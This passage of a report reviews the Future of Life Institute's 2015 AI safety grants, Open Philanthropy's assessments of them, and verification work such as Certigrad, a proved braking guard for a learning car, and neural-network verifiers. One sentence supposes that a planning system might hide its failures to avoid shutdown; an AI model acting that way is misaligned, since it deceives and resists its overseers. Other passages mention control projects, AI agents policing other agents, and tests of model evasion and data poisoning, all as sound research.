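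The extra money also solved an accounting problem. FLI had to spend Musk's $6 million evenly, at $2 million a year for three years, and most applicants asked for about the same amount each year. If the panel chose a one-year project costing $100,000, that amount would go unused in each of the next two years. Funding any short projects therefore made it hard for FLI to spend its whole budget. Open Philanthropy's money did not have this restriction, and its staff also persuaded many applicants to spread their work over a longer period.

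The two contributions total $7.186 million, which matches the announcement. A later FLI page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives the total as $6.5 million for the same 37 researchers. FLI does not explain the difference of nearly $700,000, but the July figure was a plan. *And the winners are…* (Tegmark, 2015) describes the teams only as "recommended for funding". FLI paid multi-year grants as a series of one-year grants, so a project that stopped early or needed less money in its third year would have cost less than planned. The lower figure may be what FLI paid out, though this is a guess.

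### The 37 projects

The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* summarizes every winning project, but FLI did not sort the winners under the four headings. The count below is therefore this report's own. Each project is counted once, under the heading that matches the main aim in its published summary and abstract.

Projects to build or analyse methods for AI systems go under one of the four headings. Verification covers projects that would show that a system meets stated requirements. Validity covers requirements that miss what people want, or assumptions about the world that turn out to be false. Security covers threats from hostile parties, and control covers ways for people to oversee or correct a running system. All other projects go under the other categories in FLI's call.

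| Category | Projects | Principal investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | 5 | Alex Aiken, Stefano Ermon, Ramana Kumar, André Platzer, Bas Steunebrink |
| Validity | 13 | Vincent Conitzer, Thomas Dietterich, Owain Evans, Seth Herd, Fuxin Li, Percy Liang, Long Ouyang, David Parkes, Francesca Rossi, Stuart Russell, Kaj Sotala, Daniel Weld, Brian Ziebart |
| Security | 1 | Benjamin Rubinstein |
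| Control | 4 | Paul Christiano, Benja Fallenstein, Manuela Veloso, Adrian Weller |
| Policy and forecasting | 5 | Seth Baum, Nick Bostrom, Owen Cotton-Barratt, Katja Grace, Bart Selman |
| Law, ethics and economics | 5 | Peter Asaro, Heather Roff, Michael Webb, Michael Wellman, Michael Wooldridge |
| Education and outreach | 4 | Anna Salamon, Jacob Steinhardt, Moshe Vardi, Wendell Wallach |

Several of these placements are debatable. Evans and Russell proposed methods for learning what people want from their behaviour. The priorities document discusses such methods under validity, but they also matter for control. Parkes wanted to use economic theory to design rules for large numbers of interacting AI systems, so his project could count as economics. Steunebrink's project could go under control. Roff's could too, since it was about keeping autonomous weapons under meaningful human control,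 although it was mainly meant for diplomats and lawyers. If all five moved, validity would still have the most technical projects, with ten, and control would have eight. Security would have one, or two if it included Wellman's search for weaknesses that trading programs might exploit in financial markets.

Seven of the 13 validity projects were about getting a machine to do what people mean or what is morally acceptable. The simplest example comes from Ouyang, who worked on program synthesis, in which a user describes a goal and the computer finds a program to match. A user who asks for a word that starts with "a" might get back just "a". The answer meets the request as stated but is useless, much like the vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt. Ouyang proposed to model how people choose their examples and descriptions, so that the computer could infer what they meant.

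Others wanted to give machines explicit moral knowledge. Conitzer planned to use surveys and moral philosophy to find the features that affect people's moral judgements, such as rights, promises and family roles. He then planned to weigh these features using game theory and voting theory. Rossi planned to write ethical principles as constraints on a machine's choices and to limit the risk of breaking them when an action's outcome was uncertain. Weld wanted planning programs to recognise harmful side effects, because a program that searches through possible sequences of actions may choose a harmful one if nobody has specified the harm as something to avoid.

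Four other validity projects, those of Dietterich, Li, Liang and Ziebart, concerned learned models applied to unfamiliar data. This subject received much more attention in the competition than in the priorities document, which leaves learned models out of its short-term discussion of validity. Dietterich, then president of AAAI, told FLI that his project was about "unknown unknowns", meaning aspects of the world that a system's designers had not anticipated.

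The one clear security project in the competition was also on a topic that the priorities document had left out. Rubinstein proposed software to test how easily an attacker could evade a learned model or poison its training data.

Under verification, the panel funded two opposing approaches to self-modifying systems. Ramana Kumar wanted to build toy agents that reason about their own successors, using partial solutions to the Löbian obstacle that existed only as pen-and-paper proofs. Steunebrink thought the whole approach was mistaken. He argued that proofs depend on idealised assumptions about the world, and that agents relying on them gradually lose trust in their successors. He preferred systems that make small, reversible changes to themselves and keep only the ones that experience supports. Funding both was probably sensible, given how little was known in 2015.

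The control projects have less in common. Christiano wanted a system to do what its human operator would have told it to do if involved, so that a person would not have to approve every step. Fallenstein's team at MIRI planned, among other things, to improve its toy models of corrigible agents. Veloso's robots would explain their actions so that people could correct them. Weller proposed to study AI agents that police other AI agents and report misbehaviour, perhaps by setting traps. This would count as human control only if people could trust the policing agents.

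Thirteen of the 37 summaries and abstracts discuss machines that match or surpass people in general intelligence. Only six of the 23 technical projects do so. Most technical applicants evidently relied on the provision for near-term first steps.

Deep learning appears in only two of the 37 summaries, Li's and Sotala's. Li cited recent work on adversarial examples and proposed to estimate how far a network's predictions could be trusted on new data, so that a wrong prediction would not cause a robot to make a dangerous manoeuvre. Sotala wanted to find out whether deep networks could learn moral concepts the way people do. Herd's technical abstract also describes a neural network, but it is a model of motivation in the human brain. At most three projects, then, were about neural networks, and one of them, Li's, was about whether deep networks are reliable.

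FLI's list gives amounts for only five of the winners. The largest grant by far was $1.5 million to Bostrom for a joint Oxford–Cambridge centre on AI policy, or about 21% of the planned $7 million. FLI therefore reached its rough target for policy with one award. The four education and outreach grants came to $448,807, or about 6%, compared with the expected 15%.

That leaves an average of about $158,000 for each of the other 32 projects, near the bottom of the advertised range. Some received less than the advertised minimum. Katja Grace's project AI Impacts, which studies when advanced AI might arrive, got $49,310 (Grace 2015, *New funding for AI Impacts*), enough for a part-time researcher for a year. Aiken's project on machine-checked proofs received $100,813 (Future of Life Institute, *Verifying Deep Mathematical Properties of AI Systems*).

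### Open Philanthropy's assessments

Open Philanthropy explained its grant in a long public note soon after the competition. It was pleased with the quality of the proposals and the panel's decisions, and especially liked the projects on transparency, robustness to changes of context, and estimating uncertainty. But it thought cutting-edge topics, such as deep learning, were "somewhat under-represented" among the winners.

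The note suggests a possible cause. On the advice of AI experts who had reviewed the first round, FLI told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 had a better chance, although its own call had set the minimum at roughly that amount. Finalists had to write a long proposal for a rather small sum, and some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew between rounds. Open Philanthropy never managed to ask them why, but several other applicants who were thinking of withdrawing complained to its staff about the length of the proposal relative to the money. Those applicants stayed in.

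There are other plausible explanations. Only researchers at universities and other non-profit institutions could receive money, which excluded much of the best deep-learning research. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, for example, came from a team at Google. FLI's rule also counted against topics that companies were eager to fund. The priorities document, which FLI gave to applicants as a guide, hardly mentions neural networks. The rejected proposals are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the panel turned down deep-learning projects or received few of them.

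Open Philanthropy published a second assessment in April 2017, when the projects had been running for a year and a half. It describes Dario Amodei's role on the review panel. Amodei was one of Open Philanthropy's scientific advisers, and a year after the competition he became a lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. He argued for advancing 11 proposals to the second round, and ten advanced. Open Philanthropy believed, but was not certain, that none of the ten would have advanced without him. Four of them won grants, the panel rejected four, and the other two either lost or withdrew.

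The ten proposals had already passed the first round, so their four successes can't fairly be compared with the one-in-eight success rate for the whole competition. A fair comparison would use the success rate of all full proposals, but neither organisation has said how many there were. If Open Philanthropy is right about the first round, one adviser was responsible for four of the 37 awards.

About eight projects were below the cut-off when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. Judging by their first-year reports, six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Some of the eight might have won grants without Open Philanthropy's contribution, if the panel had cut other grants to make room.

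FLI's count of 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops is the most concrete evidence of the programme's output, though both numbers somewhat overstate it. The publication list on FLI's later page also has 43 entries, so it is probably the source of the first number. It includes a working paper and two technical reports, one of them from 2013, two years before the competition. The 87 workshops include those that grantees only attended. Even so, the list has papers from several leading machine-learning conferences, which is respectable for projects that were at most about a year old.

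A more serious worry is that some of this work would have happened anyway. By 2017 Open Philanthropy had become "somewhat more concerned" about proposals that mentioned AI safety but continued research their applicants were already doing. It did not say which projects it meant. FLI allowed for near-term first steps, which made such relabelling easy, and a researcher with six weeks to write a proposal would naturally start from existing work.

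But it is hard to say where relabelling begins. In his summary, Platzer openly proposes to extend KeYmaera, a tool he had already built to verify systems such as aircraft and cars, to systems that make heavier use of AI. The priorities document called for this kind of extension. A project becomes relabelling only if the AI part never gets done, which a reviewer can't tell from a summary.

Some grants probably also made little difference because the work would have happened anyway. According to Open Philanthropy, eight went to people or organisations in the effective altruism community who would probably have pursued similar projects without them. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and many of its members already worried about AI. At least some of six policy and strategy projects would probably have gone ahead too. But four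 projects seemed particularly likely to help the field grow, and another nine were promising and unlikely to have happened without the competition. So the programme made a clear and useful difference in perhaps a third of its projects, or somewhat more, which does not seem bad for a first attempt in a new field.

These judgements come from interested parties. The 2017 ratings of individual projects are largely Daniel Dewey's, and he had co-written the priorities document and helped FLI run the competition before he joined Open Philanthropy. FLI staff also reviewed both assessments before publication. Dewey had low confidence in the ratings because he had not studied the projects in depth.

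Both assessments nevertheless contain criticism. In 2015, for instance, Open Philanthropy reported that when it read the first-round proposals, it found considerably fewer very strong ones than FLI's poll of reviewers had led it to expect. It attributed this partly to the fact that FLI was asking Open Philanthropy for money while also advising it on how good the proposals were.

Open Philanthropy saw the grant mainly as a way to build a field. By that standard, individual papers matter less than whether researchers in neighbouring areas start working on safety. The best example of this field-building is "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild", a workshop that Jacob Steinhardt, then at Stanford, organised with Dietterich, Liang, Weller and two MIRI researchers at the International Conference on Machine Learning in June 2016. Participants discussed how to train classifiers that withstand attacks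 on their training and test data, and how to guarantee that a learned policy obeys stated rules.

According to an account of the workshop on the Future of Life Institute's page, "a research community is coalescing nicely around these questions". One of the organisers appears to have written the account, so some enthusiasm is to be expected. But the workshop did bring MIRI staff and mainstream machine-learning researchers together at one of the field's main conferences, and most of its topics concerned narrow robustness. Steinhardt also advised Open Philanthropy.

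The same month, MIRI ran a 22-day series of talks and workshops with the Future of Humanity Institute, which drew more than 50 people from 25 institutions. One workshop was about systems that fail gracefully and detectably. Its organisers noted that the standard learning guarantees fail under distribution shift, and that a system capable of planning might hide its failures to avoid shutdown. This is a broad view of robustness, which treats distribution shift and resistance to shutdown as parts of one problem.

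The other main piece of evidence concerns the NSF. One of its programme directors contacted Russell, who persuaded the agency to include wording similar to FLI's in a call for research on intelligent systems that monitor and assess themselves. Attracting money from an agency that FLI had expected to reject such projects would be a considerable success for field-building. However, Open Philanthropy understood that the official had approached Russell partly because of the open letter, and did not know whether the competition had also played a part. It was even less sure about a DARPA programme on explainable AI, since it had no specific evidence of a connection. Both cases show at most that the FLI campaign as a whole had influence, and the letter cost far less than the $7 million competition.

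### The 2018 round

FLI opened a second round in December 2017. It said that AI safety had grown considerably by then, but that many of the newer groups and funders were concentrating on present-day machine learning. It therefore limited the round to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can outperform people at all cognitive tasks or learn to do so. Applicants could still propose intermediate work, but they had to explain clearly why AGI safety required it. The expected share for computer science and related technical fields rose to 70%, and the smallest project grants fell to about $50,000.

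The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also added an answer for researchers who hoped to repackage a mainstream research programme. It called this "fishing for money" and said it would not support such proposals or renew any it had accepted by mistake. Open Philanthropy had described the same problem eight months earlier, though FLI did not say what prompted its warning.

In 2015 FLI wanted AI that was robust "in the sense that the benefits are guaranteed". The 2018 call changed this to benefits that "have some guarantees", a small edit that weakens the meaning of robustness. FLI gave no reason, and the change may have been only stylistic. The new wording is easier to defend, since verification theorems and learning bounds both come with conditions. Both versions of the sentence end with "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

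## Verification: machine-checked proofs about learning systems

Two papers supported by FLI grants contain machine-checked theorems about learning systems and state most of the theorems' conditions. *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* (Selsam, Liang and Dill, 2017) proves that a training program computes its gradients correctly. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) uses a proof about a car's motion to restrict what a learning controller may do.

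Both papers acknowledge FLI. Fulton and Platzer worked at Carnegie Mellon, where Platzer held one of the 37 grants. Selsam and colleagues, at Stanford, give a grant number but no project title. Their money probably came from Alex Aiken's project, which proposed using the same method on a different target, algorithms that update probabilities based on evidence. But Percy Liang also had an FLI grant, so the money may have come from his.

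A proof can cover infinitely many cases, which could never all be tested one at a time. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, an essay on LessWrong, illustrates this with the natural numbers. Every natural number is either zero or the successor of another, so a property holds for all of them if it holds for zero and passes from each number to its successor. The same reasoning applies to a car that makes a new decision every half-second for as long as it drives.

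### Certigrad

Bugs in a training program are hard to notice because training can go wrong for many other reasons. When a network stops improving, developers tend to suspect noisy data or a poor design first. Selsam and colleagues cite a bug report about Theano, a machine-learning library that had been in development for almost a decade. One model's error kept growing in the middle of training. After experiments and comparisons with other systems, the developers agreed that Theano was probably at fault, but they had not found the cause when the paper came out.

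Selsam and colleagues wrote their system, Certigrad, in Lean, an interactive proof assistant. In Lean, a programmer can write a program, state a theorem about it and construct a proof, which a small separate program checks. Their introductory example is the function log(1 + eˣ). A careless programmer might compute its slope as 1/(1 + eˣ). At x = 0 this gives one half, which is correct, so a test at that point would pass. An attempted proof gets stuck on the claim that 1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ) for every x. This claim is false, and its right-hand side is the correct formula for the slope.

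Certigrad trains models in which some of the steps draw random numbers. The aim of training is to lower the model's average cost over all possible draws, so the program needs the gradient of that average, which gives the direction in which to adjust the parameters θ. It can't try every possible draw. It takes a sample X and computes an estimate, and the main theorem concerns that estimate:

E[bprop(g, θ, X)] = ∇θ E[cost(g, X)]

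Here g is the model, *bprop* is Certigrad's procedure and E is the average over the random draws. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that any one estimate may be too high or too low, but the errors average to zero.

The theorem holds only under certain conditions, such as that every step in the model has its own identifier and that the relevant gradients and integrals exist. Selsam and colleagues had overlooked several of these conditions and noticed them only because they could not complete the proof without them. While working on the proof, they also found two mistakes in a short piece of code that stores intermediate results to save time. They then wrote another program to prove that a particular model meets the conditions, and applied it to the model they trained.

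Selsam and colleagues assumed the standard facts of calculus without proving them from first principles. This saves a lot of work but is risky, because a single false assumption makes every theorem provable. For example, assuming that x/x = 1 without excluding x = 0 gives 0 = 0 × 1 = 0 × (0/0) = (0 × 0)/0 = 0/0 = 1. Certigrad's first draft rested on faulty assumptions because they had deliberately left out some conditions to make the work easier. When they restored those conditions, the main theorem needed two more conditions, but the program did not change.

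To test Certigrad in practice, the researchers used it to train a small network that learns to compress and regenerate images of handwritten digits, and compared it with Google's TensorFlow on two processor cores. The error fell at the same rate in both, but Certigrad took 7% longer for each pass through the data. The proof adds nothing to the running time because Lean checks it once, during development. Most of the running time is spent multiplying matrices, which Certigrad leaves to an existing library called Eigen.

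The proof does not cover Eigen or floating-point arithmetic. The theorem applies to the running program only if Eigen's operations match the ones that Selsam and colleagues reasoned about. The theorem is also about real numbers of unlimited precision, while a computer stores only approximations. The difference can matter even in the introductory example, eˣ/(1 + eˣ), which a programmer could prove correct for every real number. At x = 1000, the correct answer is almost exactly 1, but in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic e¹⁰⁰⁰ is too large to store and becomes "infinity", so the program divides infinity by infinity and returns an error value.

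Selsam and colleagues accept that floating-point numbers technically invalidate the specification, but they regard rounding as a separate, well-understood source of error that further proofs could in principle rule out. That seems fair for a first attempt.

More importantly, the theorem doesn't cover what a model learns. The road-sign reader trained only on summer photographs could have had provably correct gradients and still failed in winter.

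### The braking theorem

*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016), an earlier paper from Platzer's group, works out how much space a vehicle needs in order to avoid a stationary obstacle. Suppose that a car travels at speed v, can always brake at b or harder, accelerates at up to A, and waits at most ε seconds between decisions. It may accelerate only if the gap to the obstacle is greater than

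v²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

The first term is the braking distance from the current speed. The second is the distance the car covers before its next decision, plus the extra braking distance for the speed it gains in that time.

A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) brakes at 5 m/s², accelerates at up to 2 m/s² and decides every half-second. If it brakes immediately, it stops in 400/10 = 40 m. If it first accelerates for half a second, it travels 10.25 m, reaches 21 m/s and needs another 44.1 m to stop. It may therefore accelerate only if the gap is at least about 54.4 m. The rule always allows braking, which stops the car in time as long as the gap exceeds 40 m.

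The proof is an induction over decisions. It starts from a state in which the gap exceeds the braking distance at the current speed. Braking keeps this true. Accelerating also keeps it true, because a car that had more than 54.35 m will have more than 44.1 m half a second later, which is enough to stop from 21 m/s. Every allowed decision preserves the property, so the car never reaches the obstacle. Platzer's group checked the proof with KeYmaera, which can reason about both the discrete decisions and the continuous motion between them.

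If obstacles can move, the car needs more space. The corresponding formula adds 9.4 m for a pedestrian who walks at up to 2 m/s. No car can guarantee that nobody will ever walk into it, so the moving-obstacle theorem guarantees only that there is no contact while the car is moving. This is a sensible requirement, but a car that stops abruptly in the fast lane of a motorway also meets it. The paper also proves a stricter version in which the car must leave other road users enough room to stop. A proof can't settle which version to use, because that is a judgement about who should be responsible for avoiding a collision.

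### Using the theorem to restrict a learner

The braking theorem permits many safe ways of driving, but some are useless, such as never moving. Fulton and Platzer therefore let a reinforcement-learning program choose among the permitted actions. A method called ModelPlex turns the theorem into two arithmetic checks that run while the car drives, and proves that the checks are correct.

The *controller monitor* tests whether the theorem permits a proposed action. In the example above, it would reject acceleration at a gap of 50 m. The *model monitor* compares the car's actual motion with the predicted motion. After half a second of full acceleration from 20 m/s, the car should be moving at 21 m/s and have travelled 10.25 m. As long as the actual motion matches the prediction, the learner may choose only actions that the controller monitor accepts.

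Fulton and Platzer proved that a learner restricted in this way never enters an unsafe state if the model of the world is accurate. The result also holds during training, which is valuable because a reinforcement learner normally learns that an action is bad by trying it. It holds for any learning algorithm, so nobody has to analyse the learner, whether it is a small table or a network with billions of weights.

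They tested the idea in a simulation of adaptive cruise control, in which a car follows another without hitting it or falling too far behind. The learner used Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a table of the expected reward for each action in each state. After 100,000 training steps, they ran the resulting controllers from 12,848 starting positions, excluding any from which even full braking would end in a crash.

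| Outcome | With the monitors | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 0 | 10,492 |
| Loses the car in front | 12,375 | 2,284 |
| Follows steadily | 473 | 72 |

The restricted learner never crashed, as the theorem guarantees, but it lost the car in front from 96% of the starting positions, which made it nearly useless as a cruise control. The unrestricted learner was even worse at following steadily, which suggests that the problem was mostly the crude learning method, Q-learning, which Fulton and Platzer chose for its simplicity. They call their experiments preliminary.

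### When the model is wrong

If the road is icy and the car can brake at only 3 m/s², stopping from 20 m/s takes 400/6 = 66.7 m. A monitor that still assumes 5 m/s² will let the car accelerate at a gap of just over 54.4 m. Half a second later the car is doing 21 m/s with about 44 m left. Even if it brakes from then on, it hits the obstacle at about 13 m/s, or 48 km/h. The theorem is still true, because it applies only to cars that can brake at 5 m/s². This car can't, so in the priorities document's terms the assumption φ is false.

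The model monitor would detect the ice, but too late. While the car accelerates, its motion matches the prediction exactly. They first differ after half a second of braking, when the car is moving at 19.5 m/s instead of the predicted 18.5 m/s. By then the car has about 34 m left and needs 63 m to stop.

An engineer could assume icy roads from the start by setting b to 3, which requires no new proof because the proof treats b as a symbol. But the car would then need about 84 m before accelerating, even on dry roads. More cautious assumptions make the guarantee more reliable but the car less useful, and at some point its owner will switch the system off.

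Once the model monitor detects a mismatch, Fulton and Platzer's system lifts the restriction and lets the learner take any action. This gives the learner the most freedom exactly when there is no longer a guarantee. They reason that the list of safe actions came from a model that has just turned out to be wrong, so there is no good reason to stick to it. On ice, for instance, the best action might be one that the model would have ruled out. The argument is sound but incomplete, because a learner that has rarely or never met such conditions may well choose something worse than braking. A fixed emergency routine would be more predictable, though its designer would need some model of the emergency too.

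In a second experiment, Fulton and Platzer moved the cars two units closer together with a probability of 5%. The restricted learner then crashed from three to seven starting positions, depending on how long it had trained, while the unrestricted one crashed from more than 10,000. They also rewarded the learner for returning to conditions that the model describes, which reduced the crashes from 41 to 34 when the disturbance had a probability of 50%. That difference is too small to mean much without repeated runs. These disturbances were much milder than ice, because the model was correct again immediately after each one.

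The group's next step was to keep several models instead of one. Platzer's talk on this work, *Safe AI for CPS*, proposed learning that updates its model to cope with uncertainty about which one is right. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019), by Fulton and Platzer, addressed the problem of wrong models. Keeping several models helps if one of them fits the road. An engineer who included models of dry tarmac and ice would still have no guarantee for loose gravel or a burst tyre, unless one of the models happened to cover it. Work on such guards continues, for example in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025), which builds on the same research.

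### Verifying the network itself

Both FLI-supported projects verified software that surrounds a learned model. Certigrad's theorem is about the program that trains the model, and Fulton and Platzer's is about a guard that limits its actions. Neither proof requires examining the trained weights, which is a large part of why the projects worked but also limits them. For example, a car's guard needs a reliable measurement of the gap ahead, and if a neural network supplies that measurement from a camera image, the car's safety depends on that network.

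Serious attempts to prove properties of trained networks on a useful scale began with Reluplex, which Guy Katz, Clark Barrett, David Dill and two colleagues presented in 2017. Dill was also one of the three people who developed Certigrad. Most units in the networks they studied apply a rule called ReLU, which passes on a positive input and outputs zero otherwise. Fixing which of these two cases applies to each unit makes the whole network a linear function, which standard methods can analyze exactly. But there are too many combinations to check one by one, since a network with 300 such units has 2³⁰⁰ of them, or about 10⁹⁰. Reluplex puts off splitting a unit into its two cases for as long as it can, and usually has to examine only a tiny fraction of the combinations.

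Katz and his colleagues applied it to 45 networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. One property was that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. People can write a precise version of this requirement because the networks have only five inputs, such as distance and speed, each with a plain meaning.

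Fulton and Platzer pointed out that such methods suit a system that has finished learning before anyone relies on it, but don't help one that has to behave safely while it learns.

Most of the leading tools now propagate bounds. They start from the range of possible inputs and compute the range of possible outputs layer by layer. Suppose an input x lies between −1 and 1, one unit computes ReLU(x), another computes ReLU(−x), and the network adds the two. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so adding their upper bounds gives 2. The true maximum is 1, because the two units are never active together. To prove that the sum stays below 1.5, a tool splits the problem into x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0. In each case one unit outputs zero and the bound falls to 1. When a network has many units, the tool has to choose well which few to split.

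Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition, most recently in July 2026. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 30 sets of tasks with 553 networks. The smallest networks have about 100 parameters, and the largest, an image classifier called VGGNet16, has 138 million. The ACAS Xu networks, still used as a benchmark, have about 13,000. A network's inclusion in the organisers' list doesn't mean that any tool verified it, because a tool can run out of time on a task, in which case it scores nothing.

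The largest network also makes the scale of verification look more impressive than it is. Some of its 18 tasks let an attacker change only a single pixel, which leaves very little for a tool to check. The vision transformers, whose design is closer to that of today's language models, have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Their designers kept them shallow and narrow so that verification would be feasible. They classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, more than two million times as many.

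In many of the competition's tasks, verification tools must determine whether a small change to a particular input can change a network's answer. This property is easy to state formally because it requires only a photograph and a limit on the size of the change, but nobody can state in the same way that a network recognises every cyclist. One set of tasks is designed to address this problem with a network that generates camera images of a vehicle at a chosen distance. The tools must prove that another network correctly estimates the distance from the generated image, to within a margin. The proof covers a continuous range of images, which is an advance on testing single photographs. But it covers only images that the generator can produce, and whether those resemble a real road depends on the generator, which is itself a learned model.

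The gap between real and floating-point numbers also remains. In earlier editions of the competition, the organisers allowed for rounding by accepting counterexamples that slightly broke the stated limits. Ladner and colleagues explain that a tool that proved a property and a tool that "refuted" it could then both be marked correct. Since 2026, an input has to satisfy its limits exactly. If the network's output falls short of breaking the property by up to 0.0001, the tool still gets full marks, but the organisers do not use its result to mark another tool wrong.

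Engineers should eventually be able to combine proofs about a network with proofs about the code around it. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke et al., 2025) describes a tool for verifying programs that contain both learned components and ordinary code. An obvious candidate would be a car whose camera network feeds a verified braking controller.

### Guaranteed Safe AI and its critics

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed extending this kind of verification to very capable AI, in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their co-authors included Russell, Tegmark, Barrett from Reluplex, and Christian Szegedy, who first reported adversarial examples in deep networks. The proposal has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a checkable proof that the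 system meets the specification according to the world model. In the braking example, the world model is the equations of motion, the specification is that the gap stays positive, and the verifier is KeYmaera. The proposal is essentially the φ and ψ of 2015 on a much larger scale, except that the world model can include probabilities and the guarantee can be an upper limit on the chance of harm.

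The effort of writing proofs has always been a practical objection to such plans, and AI is now reducing it. In 2025 the company Harmonic reported that its system Aristotle had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, with proofs checked in Lean. Lean was new when Selsam and colleagues used it in 2017, and they had to develop their own mathematical libraries. They also noted that nobody has to understand a machine-checked proof to trust it, which makes AI-written proofs attractive. A proof that passes the checker is valid even if an unreliable or hostile AI system wrote it, so people need to read only the theorem and its assumptions.

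This protection doesn't extend to verification tools that AI systems write. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used Anthropic's Claude Code to build Vibecheck in two months, and it came second of 13 tools in the 2026 competition. That is impressive, given that the winner, α,β-CROWN, draws on a long series of research papers. But a bug in a verifier can produce a false guarantee. The organisers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award only 10 for a right one.

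A deeper objection is that neither the world nor human wishes can be specified well enough. Steunebrink covered both problems in his 2015 abstract for the Future of Life Institute, where his complaint about idealised assumptions extended to "the constraints we mean to impose". For example, proving that a new drug designed by an AI system will harm nobody would require a far better model of the human body than any that exists, and a definition of harm that accounts for side effects patients would willingly accept.

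Better provers don't help with this problem. Even if an AI system proved the braking theorem in a fraction of a second, the car would still crash on the ice. AI may help people build better world models, but people still have to judge whether those models are accurate, because a proof checker can't.

Supporters have two reasonable answers. A safety specification only has to rule out certain disasters, not capture everything people want, and that is probably easier. And a model can be useful without being exact if it errs on the side of caution, for example by assuming that every road is icy. Both answers are most convincing for systems with a narrow job and few ways to affect the world. They are much weaker for a general-purpose assistant that talks to millions of people, because almost any harm it does depends on what those people decide to do.

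In a reply to *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a critical essay on LessWrong, one supporter of formal methods agreed that it is worth understanding why they have not spread more widely. He also agreed that replacing current technology with provably safe versions "may involve great hardship and loss of life". He still argued for going ahead because he expected attackers to become much more powerful over the next decade and AI systems to become much better at mathematics.

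That case is strongest for ordinary software, where requirements such as "no program reads another's memory" are short and fairly uncontroversial. If AI made such proofs easy to produce, guarantees like seL4's could become normal for the software that AI systems run on well before anyone could prove much about the systems themselves.

Experts asked about near-term priorities have mostly favoured other work. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 specialists to rate research areas in AI reliability and security by importance and by how much progress an extra $10 million could buy within two years. Six of the ten highest-ranked areas concerned better tests for dangerous capabilities, and practical evaluation and monitoring generally ranked above theoretical work. However, several of the top areas received only three or four ratings, and the two-year limit counts against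 any programme that must first build a model of the world.

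## Validity: learned models that meet unfamiliar data

A proof about a car's brakes does not apply on ice, because its environment assumption, φ, is false there. For a model trained on examples, φ is usually the assumption that new data come from the same source as the training data, which is harder to check than a road's grip. The road-sign reader trained on summer photographs produces readings just as quickly in winter, and nobody knows how many are wrong until someone labels the winter photographs by hand.

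Percy Liang received $255,160 for a project on this problem, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Predictable AI via Failure Detection and Robustness*. In his abstract, Liang describes such failures as "often silent and difficult to diagnose" and proposes to detect them while a system is running and switch to a reasonable fallback. Thomas Dietterich, Brian Ziebart and Fuxin Li had grants for related work.

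### Estimating errors without labels

In *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (2016), Steinhardt and Liang showed how to estimate a model's error on new, unlabelled data. In the conference version they thank FLI for a grant, presumably Liang's, since Steinhardt's own award was for a summer programme for gifted high-school students.

The simplest version needs three programs that answer the same yes-or-no question. Suppose each decides whether a photograph shows a stop sign, and outputs +1 for yes and −1 for no. One uses the sign's shape, one its colour and one its lettering. Without labels nobody can count the right answers, but anyone can count how often two programs agree. The product of two answers is +1 if they agree and −1 if they don't. Say the average product is 0.48 for shape and colour, 0.42 for shape and lettering, and 0.56 for colour and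 lettering. (An average of 0.48 means agreement on 74% of the photographs.)

Let *a* be a program's accuracy minus its error rate, so that a program with 80% accuracy has *a* = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Assume that the programs err independently given the true label, and that each is equally accurate on both classes. The average product for any pair is then the product of their *a* values:

a₁a₂ = 0.48, a₁a₃ = 0.42, a₂a₃ = 0.56

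Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives a₁² = 0.48 × 0.42 / 0.56 = 0.36, so a₁ = 0.6. Then a₂ = 0.8 and a₃ = 0.7. The programs are therefore right 80%, 90% and 85% of the time, and the calculation uses no labels. Two programs would not have been enough, because a₁a₂ = 0.48 also fits accuracies of 75% and 98%.

The equations have one other solution, in which all three values are negative and the programs are wrong most of the time. Agreement between the programs can't rule it out. Steinhardt and Liang give the example of a digit reader whose users swap the meanings of 0 and 1 after training, which changes every correct answer but not the images. Their method picks the matching of labels that gives the model the lowest risk, which they call the "optimistic" risk. This equals the true risk as long as the model's scores still favour the right labels on average.

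Statisticians had used agreement in this way since Dawid and Skene in 1979. The older methods could handle more than two classes, but they mostly dealt with answers that were simply right or wrong. Steinhardt and Liang extended the idea to losses that depend on how confident a model is, such as the log loss, which punishes confident mistakes heavily. They replace the three programs with three parts of one input, called views, and use a model that adds up a score from each. They describe each view's accuracy with a table of the average score it gives every label, for each possible true label. They recover these tables, and the frequency of each class, from the average two-way and three-way products of the scores.

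The number of unlabelled examples needed grows roughly as the cube of the number of classes in practice, but does not depend on the size of the input or the model. More are needed if some class is rare, and no number is enough if the views carry no information about the label. The new data need not resemble the training data. The method also extends to sequences, where the views can be what comes before a given point, what is at that point, and what comes after.

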